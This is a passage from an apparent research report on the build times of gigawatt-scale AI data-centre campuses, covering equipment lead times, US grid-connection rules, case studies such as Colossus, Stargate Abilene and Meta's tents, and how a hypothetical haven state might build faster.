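Wylie (2026), in *Long Lead Equipment*, reports that transformers for Asia-Pacific data centres often take more than a year to arrive, even though China makes most of the region's equipment. He also finds that suppliers favour customers with large purchasing budgets, which could be a problem for newcomers.

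Gulf buyers can order from the same exporters, and the region has a growing electrical industry. A wait of 12 to 18 months seems a reasonable guess for a large transformer there, but shipping makes it less certain. During the conflict in the Middle East, the shipping company Maersk suspended all passages through the Strait of Hormuz and sent ships around Africa, which added only 8 to 15 days to voyages between Asia and Europe. But ports inside the Gulf have no other sea route, and hauling a 300-tonne transformer overland from another coast is slow and difficult.

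A haven would probably get transformers sooner than an American developer would. It could accept a standard Chinese design, waive its own supplier rules or take spares from the national utility. Other states couldn't easily stop this by pressuring Western manufacturers.

### Switchgear and circuit breakers

Medium-voltage switchgear comes in fairly standard models. By 2026, waits in the Americas had settled at between the low 30s and 40 weeks, according to *Supply chain*, a survey by the construction consultancy Linesight. Rystad gives 24 to 32 weeks for standard systems. But McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* puts the wait in North America at up to 80 weeks, so the average is a poor guide for a buyer with unusual requirements.

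Demand is still growing quickly. Data centres' purchases of electrical equipment have risen by 80% since 2025, according to the manufacturer Hubbell (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

High-voltage circuit breakers are harder to get. They have to interrupt fault currents of tens of thousands of amps within a few hundredths of a second, at full transmission voltage. Rystad puts the wait at two to three years in Europe and North America, about twice as long as in 2019. A builder who found a transformer in 12 months could still wait another year or more for the breakers that protect it.

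### Backup generators

In Linesight's American data, large backup generators have the longest wait. It rose from 60–70 weeks in 2024 to 100–105 weeks through 2025 and into 2026. Wylie reports waits of almost two years in some Asia-Pacific cases.

Backup generators are also the easiest equipment on this list to leave out. A company serving paying customers can't let its data centre lose power, but a developer training a model can save progress regularly and resume after a power cut. Batteries can cover the minutes needed for an orderly shutdown. A builder who cared only about finishing a model quickly could start training without diesel generators and add them later, at the risk of losing days to outages.

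### Chillers and liquid cooling

*Chiller Lead Times Now Set the Construction Calendar* (2026), an article in the lifestyle magazine Resident, claims that cooling equipment often decides when a large data centre can open. Linesight's figures make that doubtful as a general rule. In early 2026, most mechanical plant in the United States and Canada had lead times of 26 to 40 weeks, and the worldwide range for chillers, cooling towers and similar equipment was 20 to 43 weeks. Prices for the main cooling systems had risen by only about 10–12% since early 2024, which suggests there was no acute shortage.

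Chillers may take longer to arrive in Asia. Wylie, of Linesight, writes that delivery there often takes more than a year. This is hard to reconcile with Linesight's own worldwide range, so builders in Asia should probably allow for the longer wait.

Liquid-cooled racks change what a builder has to buy. The flow needed to carry heat away is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Cooling a 100 kW rack takes 2.4 litres of water or 8,300 litres of air a second if the coolant warms by 10 °C. Dense racks therefore need pipes, manifolds that split the flow between servers, and *coolant distribution units* (CDUs). A CDU pumps coolant through the racks, filters it and transfers its heat to the building's water loop. If each CDU handled 2 MW, a campus with 1 GW of IT power would need about 500, plus spares. The halls still need some air handlers, because fans usually cool part of the equipment.

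There is no well-established average wait for coolant distribution units (CDUs). Sales of data-centre cooling equipment grew by almost 50% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, led by direct liquid cooling, according to figures from the market researchers Dell'Oro reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Dell’Oro*. Part of the increase may come from counting a new category of equipment, but manufacturers do seem able to expand production. CDUs consist mostly of pumps, filters and heat exchangers, so the wait is probably closer to a chiller's than to a transformer's. Customers also have to test a new supplier's units carefully, since a leak or dirty coolant could ruin very expensive racks.

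Liquid-cooled chips can often work with much warmer water than an air-cooled hall needs. In a cool climate, outdoor fans alone can then remove most of the heat for much of the year, and the site needs fewer chillers. This helps less in the Gulf, where summer air can be hotter than the cooling water needs to be.

### What water and air cooling demand of a site

A cooling tower needs a large and reliable water supply. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing one megawatt-hour of heat takes up to 1.5 cubic metres. A campus that gives off 1 GW around the clock would evaporate:

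1,000 MW × 24 hours × 1.5 m³ = 36,000 m³ a day

The operator also has to drain some water to stop minerals building up, which might bring the total to 45,000 m³. That is as much as 300,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. Treated sewage can replace drinking water, but the builder then needs a pipeline and perhaps a treatment plant.

Air-cooled chillers avoid this but take up more space. The early phase of Colossus 2 had 121 chillers for about 200 MW, so a gigawatt would need around 600 at that ratio. The chillers must be far enough apart that they don't draw in one another's hot exhaust. On a hot day, an air-cooled chiller typically removes about three units of heat per unit of electricity, while a water-cooled system removes about five, counting the electricity used by its pumps and fans. Removing 1 GW of heat would therefore take about 330 MW of electricity with air cooling or 200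 MW with water cooling. The difference is roughly the output of four 35 MW turbines.

A desert haven with plenty of gas would probably accept the higher electricity use. Johor is humid but gets much more rain, so cooling towers make more sense there if the authorities allow the water use.

### How builders shorten the wait

Most workarounds involve ordering before the design is ready. Developers order materials up to 24 months ahead, according to figures from the property firm JLL in DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. Connect CRE reports that some hold six to twelve months of stock. Others buy factory slots at a premium before choosing a site, or refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. Outsiders who learned of an early order might still not know where the campus would be.

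Standard designs make ordering early less risky, because a developer with several sites can send identical equipment to whichever is ready first. But once a builder has committed to a chiller, a later change in rack density may force an expensive redesign. More than half of data-centre projects in 2025 still suffered construction delays of three months or more, according to JLL.

| Component | Wait | Date of figure | Region | Source | Usual workaround |
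|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up transformer | 143 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | United States | Wood Mackenzie | Buying a factory slot early |
| Power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | United States | Wood Mackenzie | Refurbished unit or Chinese supplier |
| Power transformer over 100 MVA | More than 24 months | 2026 | Europe, North America | Power Peak Digest | Buying a factory slot early |
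| Transformer for a data centre | Often over a year | July 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Wylie | Owner orders directly from the factory |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer | 46 weeks on average | Q2 2025 | United States | Wood Mackenzie | Bulk pre-order of one standard model |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 2–3 years | 2026 | Europe, North America | Power Peak Digest | Ordering with or before the transformer |
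| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear | Low 30s to 40 weeks | 2026 | Americas | Linesight | Standard models |
| Large backup generator | 100–105 weeks | 2026 | Americas | Linesight | Stockpiling, or opening without it |
| Backup generator | Almost two years in some cases | July 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Wylie | Stockpiling, or opening without it |
| Chiller | About 26–40 weeks | Q1 2026 | United States, Canada | Linesight | Standard designs and bulk pre-orders |
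| Chiller | Often over a year | July 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Wylie | Owner orders directly from the factory |
| Cooling tower | About 20–43 weeks | 2026 | Worldwide | Linesight | Standard designs and bulk pre-orders |
| Coolant distribution unit | No established average | – | – | – | Approving several suppliers in advance |

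## Getting a grid connection

A *grid connection* consists of the studies, agreements and construction work that let a site draw power from the public network. Getting one depends on how much spare capacity the local network has and who else wants that capacity, unlike getting a turbine or a chiller. A gigawatt campus in the United States usually waits several years for a connection. A government that owns its utility could probably cut the wait to a year or two, but only if it already had enough power stations.

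### One application, step by step

Suppose a developer in Texas wants 1,400 MW, enough for 1 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state and has special rules for sites of 75 MW or more. The developer sends its request to the local network company, which passes it on to ERCOT with data for a stability study. In 2026, ERCOT gave developers until 10 July and network companies until 24 July.

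The developer then has to show that the project is real. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, applicants must prove that they control a site and must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) advises developers to prepare for non-refundable construction payments, large financial guarantees and long contracts with minimum bills. Projects without a tenant or financing tend to stall at this stage.

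Next come the engineering studies. A load-flow study calculates how much power each line and transformer would carry, including when one of them is out of service. For example, suppose that three lines of 800 MW each supply an area that already uses 1,000 MW. The power left for the campus would be:

- with all three lines working: 3 × 800 − 1,000 = 1,400 MW
- with one line out: 2 × 800 − 1,000 = 600 MW

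The campus would fit on a normal day, but the network company could guarantee only 600 MW until it built a fourth line.

ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2026) also lists a short-circuit study, which checks that circuit breakers could still interrupt the current in a fault, and a stability study, which simulates the seconds after a fault. Data centres can make the grid less stable because many switch to batteries or generators when the voltage dips. If 1,400 MW of demand disappears at once, power stations are producing too much and the grid's frequency rises. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has proposed rules on staying connected through voltage dips, partly because of an incident on 22 July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

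Studies stall when a developer supplies a poor model of its equipment, or when another project drops out and changes the results for the projects behind it. ERCOT used to assess projects one after another. Foley's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* explains that under the new process, Batch Zero, ERCOT studies a group of projects together and divides the available capacity among them. ERCOT originally planned to announce the allocations on 9 April 2027, about eight and a half months after the July deadline, according to an unofficial tracker, LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* (2026). An allocation becomes firm when the developer signs a connection agreement and makes the accompanying financial commitments.

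Building the network upgrades often takes longest. A new line needs a route, land rights and permits, and a substation needs transformers and high-voltage breakers, for which American buyers often wait two to three years. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, offers temporary service while upgrades are being completed. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), this service can last up to seven years, which gives some idea of how long the slowest upgrades take.

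The last step is energisation. ERCOT's rules, quoted in ZEG's *PGRR Comments* (2026), define it as the first time a facility's equipment connects to the system during commissioning. A campus may draw very little power at that point and need many more months to reach full demand, so news that a site "has a grid connection" is weak evidence of how much of it is running.

### Consumers and generators

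Many published queue statistics cover power stations waiting to connect, not data centres. These include the widely quoted American figure of about five years from request to operation. For a power station, engineers mainly study whether the network can carry its power away, whereas for a consumer such as a data centre they study whether the network can deliver enough power. Someone must also ensure that there are enough power stations to meet the consumer's demand.

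Local utilities have traditionally handled electricity consumers' connection requests and published little about them, so there is no average wait for data centres as reliable as the one for power plants. A campus with its own gas plant may need studies of both its demand and its generation if the plant also connects to the grid.

### Texas in late 2026

ERCOT's queue of large consumers totals 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand of just over 90 GW. Data centres make up about 90% of the queue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*. That is around 427 GW, 20 times the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

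Most of these data centres will probably never be built. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company could join the queue just by filling in an information form, so speculators claimed places before they had finance or permission to build. Senate Bill 6 now makes developers disclose duplicate requests, so some had probably also applied in several places for the same project. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

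ERCOT designed Batch Zero to separate the serious projects from the rest. On 3 August, however, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection and paused approvals until the audit was finished. According to Pillsbury, ERCOT announced the same day that it wouldn't send the Batch Zero classification notices due on 7 August. ERCOT now looks unlikely to meet its April date for allocations.

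The August pause covered only connections to ERCOT's grid for sites of at least 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Sites with their own power plants and no grid connection could go ahead, and parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso are on other grids. In September, Abbott therefore told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water permits for data centres, which also affected developers building their own power plants. Some construction permits still went through until the regulator shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

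The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, or roughly 1% of the cost of a campus. The uncertainty may harm projects more than the direct cost does.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the environmental regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, though only six were open to publishing their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission on 17 December. But the governor-elect,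 Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own after she takes office on 19 January.

The Abilene campus kept growing despite all this. Epoch AI estimates that its last two buildings came online around 1 November. A pause on new connections mostly affects campuses that would open two or three years later.

### The federal rules and PJM

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission in most of the country, but not on ERCOT's grid. On 18 June 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large loads. FERC's definition of a large load covers new commercial or industrial customers that need at least 50 MW at a single site and connect above 69 kV, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

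FERC wants grid operators to handle connection requests within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. The operators' proposals in November set no common national timetable. The operators mostly agree that data centres should pay for the upgrades they cause. SPP, for example, would spread upgrade costs across the region's customers only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to any site above 50 MW, so a gigawatt campus would pay almost the whole cost of a major upgrade itself.

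PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and in Washington, D.C. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth. Its connection studies take about two years. It has proposed studying power stations and large consumers together in a single 12-month process (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026), which would still be four times as long as FERC's target. PJM expects to start accepting applications for the first round in late November 2027, so the first applicants would probably get their results at the end of 2028, and any grid upgrades would come after that.

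Some of PJM's customers doubt that a combined queue would be faster. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that it would slow down both new power stations and customers' connections (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). A trade group for data centres has raised a similar objection. These critics have a point, because one troubled power station could delay consumers in the same study. PJM answers that separate studies duplicate work, and it plans to demand money earlier to keep weak projects out.

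PJM had already tried to make new data centres bring their own generating capacity or accept cuts to their power supply before an emergency. FERC rejected this on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC did approve a registry of sites that use 50 MW or more.

### Ireland and Singapore

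Some smaller countries restrict data centres much more tightly. Data centres use over a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the Irish regulator decided that new data centres could connect if they provided generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they requested.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with small competitive allocations. In the first, four winners shared about 80 MW, less than 6% of what a 1,400 MW campus needs. Much of the demand went across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

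### How applicants shorten the wait

The most promising method is to accept a *flexible connection*, in which the customer cuts its demand when the network is short of capacity. In the example with three lines, the campus could have 600 MW guaranteed and use another 800 MW whenever all three lines were working, so it could start before the fourth line was built.

| Grid operator | Service | What the customer accepts |
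|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Connection with curtailment | Cuts when local lines are overloaded |
| PJM (proposed) | Three services with limited or interruptible supply | Cuts within five minutes of an instruction; a 120-day suspension for the first failure and loss of the service for the second |
| SPP | Temporary service for up to seven years | No guarantee of supply |
| SPP (proposed) | Price-based service for one to ten years | No power when the local price exceeds $25 per MWh |

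The American Public Power Association describes the ERCOT option, and Holland & Knight describes the others. SPP's price limit is so low that the last service would probably be a poor fit for a training campus. The other options could be well worth accepting. A campus that had to shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its operating time, while one that waited three years for a guaranteed supply would lose all of its operating time during those years. Training can tolerate such shutdowns, and batteries or on-site generators could cover some of them.

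A developer can also arrange its own generation. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from 2028, from a gas plant in West Texas that won't connect to ERCOT, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. Amazon wants to take half the output of an existing Texas nuclear plant directly. ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend approval if Amazon agrees to be cut off at 30 minutes' notice in emergencies, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. Using an existing plant would avoid a wait for new turbines, but other customers would lose the power.

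Taking over a cryptocurrency mine or a closed factory can be faster still, because the site already has a grid connection. But few such sites have connections with a capacity close to a gigawatt.

### A state that owns its utility

Much of the delay in the United States comes from dividing capacity between private applicants and deciding who pays. A government that owns its utility can decide both by order. It could move one campus to the front of the queue, waive the deposits and take land for a line without years of hearings. Engineers would still have to study the connection, but they might need only a few months if they had no rival projects to model. Abbott stopped hundreds of applications within a day with his letter, and a government with more control over its grid could presumably advance a single application nearly as quickly.

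Public ownership alone doesn't guarantee this. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies Colossus 2, is a federal corporation, but the site didn't get its grid connection until more than a year and a half after work began.

Even a campus that the government favours needs a substation. If the utility has no suitable spare transformers, delivery of new ones alone might take 12 to 18 months, even from a quick Chinese supplier. Long new power lines are easier to avoid, because the government can put the campus beside an existing power station or a strong point in the network.

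Spare generation is harder to obtain, because several gigawatts of new power stations can't be built within a year or two, even with money and a guaranteed buyer. PJM's capacity auction in July fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability. To fill the gap, PJM has proposed a special purchase, with commitments of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day, or about $1.4 billion a year for the full amount. The new plants wouldn't have to be in service until the 2032/2033 delivery year, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. FERC has suspended the plan until February.

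The problem is worse on a small grid. Suppose a country has a peak demand of 10 GW and 11.5 GW of capacity, a margin of 15%. A 1.4 GW campus would reduce the margin at the peak to 100 MW, so the failure of one large turbine could cause blackouts. The government could free up capacity by closing a large factory or cutting off other customers, but people would notice.

A Gulf state would have more spare capacity in winter. Air conditioning drives its demand, which can fall to about half the summer peak, so the same country might have more than 6 GW to spare for several months, less whatever was under repair. It could run the campus from the grid in winter and use on-site turbines or slow the chips down in summer. Grid stability would then be the harder problem, because a campus drawing 1.4 GW on top of 5 GW of other demand would be 22% of the total. If the campus disconnected suddenly, it could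 bring down the whole grid unless batteries or links to neighbouring countries absorbed the surplus power.

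## How fast a whole campus can be built

The waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections overlap because a builder can order everything at once, so a campus opens when its slowest system is ready. The fastest builders have started running chips four to sixteen months after starting work on site, mostly because they had arranged the slowest parts beforehand or found a way to open without them.

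### The critical path

The opening date follows from a simple rule:

ready date = latest value, over all systems, of (order date + delivery time + installation time)

Whichever system has the latest date is on the *critical path*. Getting any other system sooner doesn't bring the opening forward by a day.

Suppose a builder starts work in month 0 on a campus with 1 GW of IT power and its own large gas turbines. In the first case, the builder orders everything when work starts. In the second, it reserved turbine slots three years earlier, already has transformers and circuit breakers in a warehouse, and rents small turbines as bridging power. The table uses rounded American delivery times for turbines and electrical equipment. The installation times, and the figures for rented turbines, chips and buildings, are rough assumptions. Each entry shows order month + delivery time + installation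 time = month ready.

| System | Everything ordered on day one | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 0 + 60 + 6 = 66 | −36 + 60 + 6 = 30, not needed for opening |
| Rented turbines | None | 0 + 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Step-up transformers | 0 + 33 + 3 = 36 | 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 |
| High-voltage breakers | 0 + 30 + 2 = 32 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Backup generators | 0 + 24 + 2 = 26 | Left out at first |
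| Buildings and fit-out | 0 + 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 0 + 20 = 20 |
| Chips and racks | 0 + 12 + 3 = 15 | 0 + 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Chillers | 0 + 9 + 4 = 13 | 0 + 9 + 4 = 13 |
| **Campus ready** | **Month 66** | **Month 20** |

The prepared builder opens almost four years sooner, although its large turbines still take 66 months from order to operation. More than half of that time passes before anyone clears the land, and the rented turbines supply power until the large ones are running. A campus can therefore open within two years even when some of its parts take five.

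A builder who rents turbines has to remove every other long wait as well to get the full benefit. Otherwise, the step-up transformers would delay the opening until month 36. Even with those in stock, the builder would still be waiting for breakers until month 32.

The rule is a little optimistic, because some jobs have to follow others. For example, technicians can't install racks until the hall has a roof. However, a campus can open one building at a time, and the first building might need only an eighth of the campus's total power.

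### What Epoch AI measured

The best available data on build times come from Epoch AI, which puts the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI dates the start from the first land clearing or construction visible in satellite images or recorded in local permits. It dates first operation from documents, or from images of a finished building with its power and cooling equipment in place. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. The gigawatt date is the first date on which it estimates that the campus's facility power has reached 1 GW.

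These dates are approximate. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, but high-resolution ones are taken irregularly, so a site might already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when an update first shows it above 1 GW. Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although they were almost exactly right at the two sites where it knew the true figure.

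The sample probably makes building look easier than it is. It consisted of American sites that companies had announced or that strong evidence linked to AI, and projects that failed before reaching a gigawatt could not add long build times to the range. Many of the dates were also forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when several campuses would pass 1 GW, and four of those predictions can now be checked against later evidence. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to 714 MW of IT power. The New Carlisle dates come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects.

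| Campus | Site work began | First operation | 1 GW, as forecast | 1 GW, on later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 2024 | By June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | September–November 2026 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | September 2025 | May 2026 | January–July 2027 (projected) |

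All four were late, by two months to more than a year. Colossus 2 still took only 13 to 16 months. Prometheus will take nearly five years or more, well outside the original range, partly because Meta changed its plan. Meta started the campus as a conventional data centre in 2017 and shifted it to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

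The growth of the fast campuses in IT power shows how unevenly capacity arrives:

| Campus | IT power at each stage |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | About 140 MW (September 2024), 280 MW (February 2025), 340 MW (June 2026) |
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW (October 2025), 490 MW (April 2026), 946 MW (June 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | 103 MW (September 2025), 206 MW (December), 412 MW (May 2026), 618 MW (September), 824 MW (November) |
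| Prometheus | 76 MW (October 2025), 368 MW (January 2026), 471 MW (August), 676 MW (November) |

The first two figures for Colossus 1 are rough, scaled from an estimate of 280 MW for about 200,000 chips. The third comes from Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus each went five months or more without any recorded increase, though some of those gaps may reflect a lack of evidence between updates.

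### The two Memphis sites

xAI advertises that it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The investment firm BOND counts this from the start of work on site to completion, and quotes the company as having been told to expect 24 months. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as built "from scratch", but that is too generous. xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, so it already had a building of about 70,000 square metres. The 122 days also leave out whatever time it spent securing 100,000 chips.

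The factory saved months of construction, and mobile generators let xAI avoid waiting years for grid power. The generators began arriving in June 2024, and the first cluster was running in September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. The local utility was supplying 150 MW by May 2025, and satellite images suggest that a second substation later doubled that supply. xAI had permits for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs at one point showed 35.

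The company says it doubled the cluster in another 92 days, a figure Heffernan repeats in *SpaceX*. Epoch AI's dates for the original and doubled cluster are 168 days apart, so the 92 days probably exclude some preparation.

xAI used much the same method at Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse built in 2023 and the site of an old Duke Energy power station across the state line, which still had high-voltage lines. The eight months between land clearing and first operation therefore leave out much of the construction. The turbines send power to the data centre over medium-voltage lines, which probably also spared xAI the wait for the largest transformers.

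The site had about 18 mobile turbines in summer 2025 and 59 by mid-May 2026, the latter totalling 1.3 GW. One rental company, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two thirds of its order book. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for June would need 1,324 MW of generation, so the site had practically no spare capacity. But batteries could cover brief failures, and the chips seldom all run at full power at the same time.

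The turbines also left the campus vulnerable to a court order. Mississippi's regulator exempted them from permits for up to a year because they stood on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that this exemption violates federal law. Campaigners sued in April 2026 and, in May, asked for an emergency shutdown. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The regulator had approved 41 permanent generators in March, but xAI had installed none by mid-May.

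### Abilene

Crusoe, the developer, began putting up the first two buildings at Abilene in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operational. Cleanview calls this the fastest timeline it has measured. The first building took 16 months from land clearing. Construction equipment was still beside the second at the time of the announcement, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* concludes from this that the building wasn't fully operational until late December.

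Preparation started well before 2024. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that another company, Lancium, was responsible for finding the land and providing the power infrastructure. The site had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which was expanded in 2024 and was large enough for the first two buildings.

That substation may have mattered more to the record than the gas turbines did. Crusoe avoided the wait for large turbines by ordering ten aeroderivatives in December 2024, and Texas approved a permit for the 360 MW plant in six days. But the plant took 13 months to build and wasn't finished until January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The first building opened before then, with only some of the turbines in place.

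The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they were operating by 23 May, but Cleanview reports that they were still offline in June. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time. OpenAI dropped plans to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

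New Carlisle, which started at about the same time and runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt first and probably cost less to build. Crusoe's chief executive puts his company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for an empty building with power. On-site power is worth paying for when connecting to the grid would take years, but a builder who already has a large grid connection can be just as fast without on-site power.

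### Meta's tents

Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years each. For the next ones, it used tents, which are large weatherproof fabric structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, the tents halved the time it takes to build computing capacity. The tents have no backup diesel generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026), so Meta also avoided the two-year wait for those.

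Meta put up its tents so quickly that the completion date came to depend on the power supply. It began clearing land for five northern tents around 1 June 2025, and all five had roofs by 18 January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. The gas plant that was to supply them wasn't running in August 2026. Epoch expected it to be fully operational around the end of November, about 18 months after clearing began. That is still faster than Meta's older buildings but slower than Abilene's first phase. Another set of tents may have to wait until mid-2028 for its power plant.

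Meta's power supplier avoided the queue for large turbines by using small machines. Each of the first two plants is rated at 200 MW and has 15 turbines and 15 piston engines, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. The southern plant was running at about 139 MW in August 2026, 14 months after construction began. Infrared drone video showed four of the six tents beside it giving off heat.

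The satellite-analysis company SynMax nevertheless lists a Meta tent project as the fastest to come online in its 2025 data. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates land clearing to 27 April 2025 and the first structures to 22 June. Either SynMax counted finished structures as online, or it was describing another of Meta's tent sites.

*83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), a Russian report, credits SpaceX with building a huge data centre in 83 days at Starbase, Texas. The satellite images from 4 September and 26 November 2026 show an empty plot turning into an industrial site with several large buildings, but they don't show that any chips are running. The site is due to have about 750 MW of its own generation, initially from 35 turbines.

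### Late and unfinished projects

Most developers build more slowly. SynMax analysed 138 American projects due online in 2025 and found that the median build was five months shorter than older planning models assumed, with large sites no slower than small ones. But developers had claimed that nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 GW, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected only about 200 to open, totalling 10 GW. SynMax sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that developers' dates are unreliable, but its numbers fit the delays at the well-documented campuses.

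SynMax also expected about 40% of the projects planned for 2026, and over 60% of those planned for 2027, to be more than three months late, according to Hardwareluxx's *Fachkräftemangel und Lieferprobleme*. One finished data centre built for Microsoft in New Jersey was unused. Cleanview reports that objections had repeatedly blocked the air permit its gas engines needed.

The companies dispute some of these findings. SynMax judged OpenAI's 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, to be behind schedule because only one of its six cleared plots showed signs of construction in early April. Huy Đức's *40% trung tâm dữ liệu AI tại Mỹ có thể chậm tiến độ* reports that Oracle insisted its sites for OpenAI were on track. Both SynMax and Oracle could be right, because the developer had promised only the first building for late 2026, and Epoch AI didn't expect the whole campus until the end of 2028.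 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still put the site's capacity at zero in July.

Contractors reported a severe shortage of electricians and pipefitters. Projects are competing for the same workers and equipment, so one builder may set a record partly by delaying others. Crusoe doesn't seem to expect to match the pace of Abilene's first phase everywhere. It plans to start its next site, in Jayton, Texas, in January 2027 and open the first building 28 months later, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*.

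### Which shortcuts would work in a haven

The legal shortcuts would work better in a haven than in the United States. A friendly government could approve turbines, pipelines and construction at once, and residents might be unable to challenge the approvals in court. Developers could also leave out backup generators or use tents without needing a special supplier base. If the haven had an empty factory near a strong substation, it would be just as useful as the one in Memphis was.

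Rented turbines would be harder for a haven to get than they were for xAI. xAI rented in the US, the largest data-centre market, from companies that already had fleets and mechanics there. Its orders made up most of one company's order book, and SpaceX then agreed to pay about $2 billion for more mobile turbines. A rich Gulf state could afford that, since it is around 5% of the cost of Colossus 2. But American suppliers might refuse to serve a haven that Washington opposed, and the haven would then depend on suppliers in other countries or on turbines its own utility already had.

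The turbines also need about 8 million cubic metres of gas a day to generate 1.4 GW at 38% efficiency. A gas exporter could build the campus beside an existing pipeline, while a country that imports its gas might have to build a pipeline or a terminal first. Even in the United States, New Mexico's land office held up a 2.45 GW project for OpenAI by blocking its pipeline.

The supply of labour depends more on the country. Thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene. Gulf states are used to bringing in large construction workforces, but engineers who have commissioned liquid-cooled AI halls are much scarcer. Most of them probably work for the big American and Chinese builders. SynMax found that location had little effect on build speed, but all the projects it reviewed were American and drew on the same national pool of suppliers and workers.

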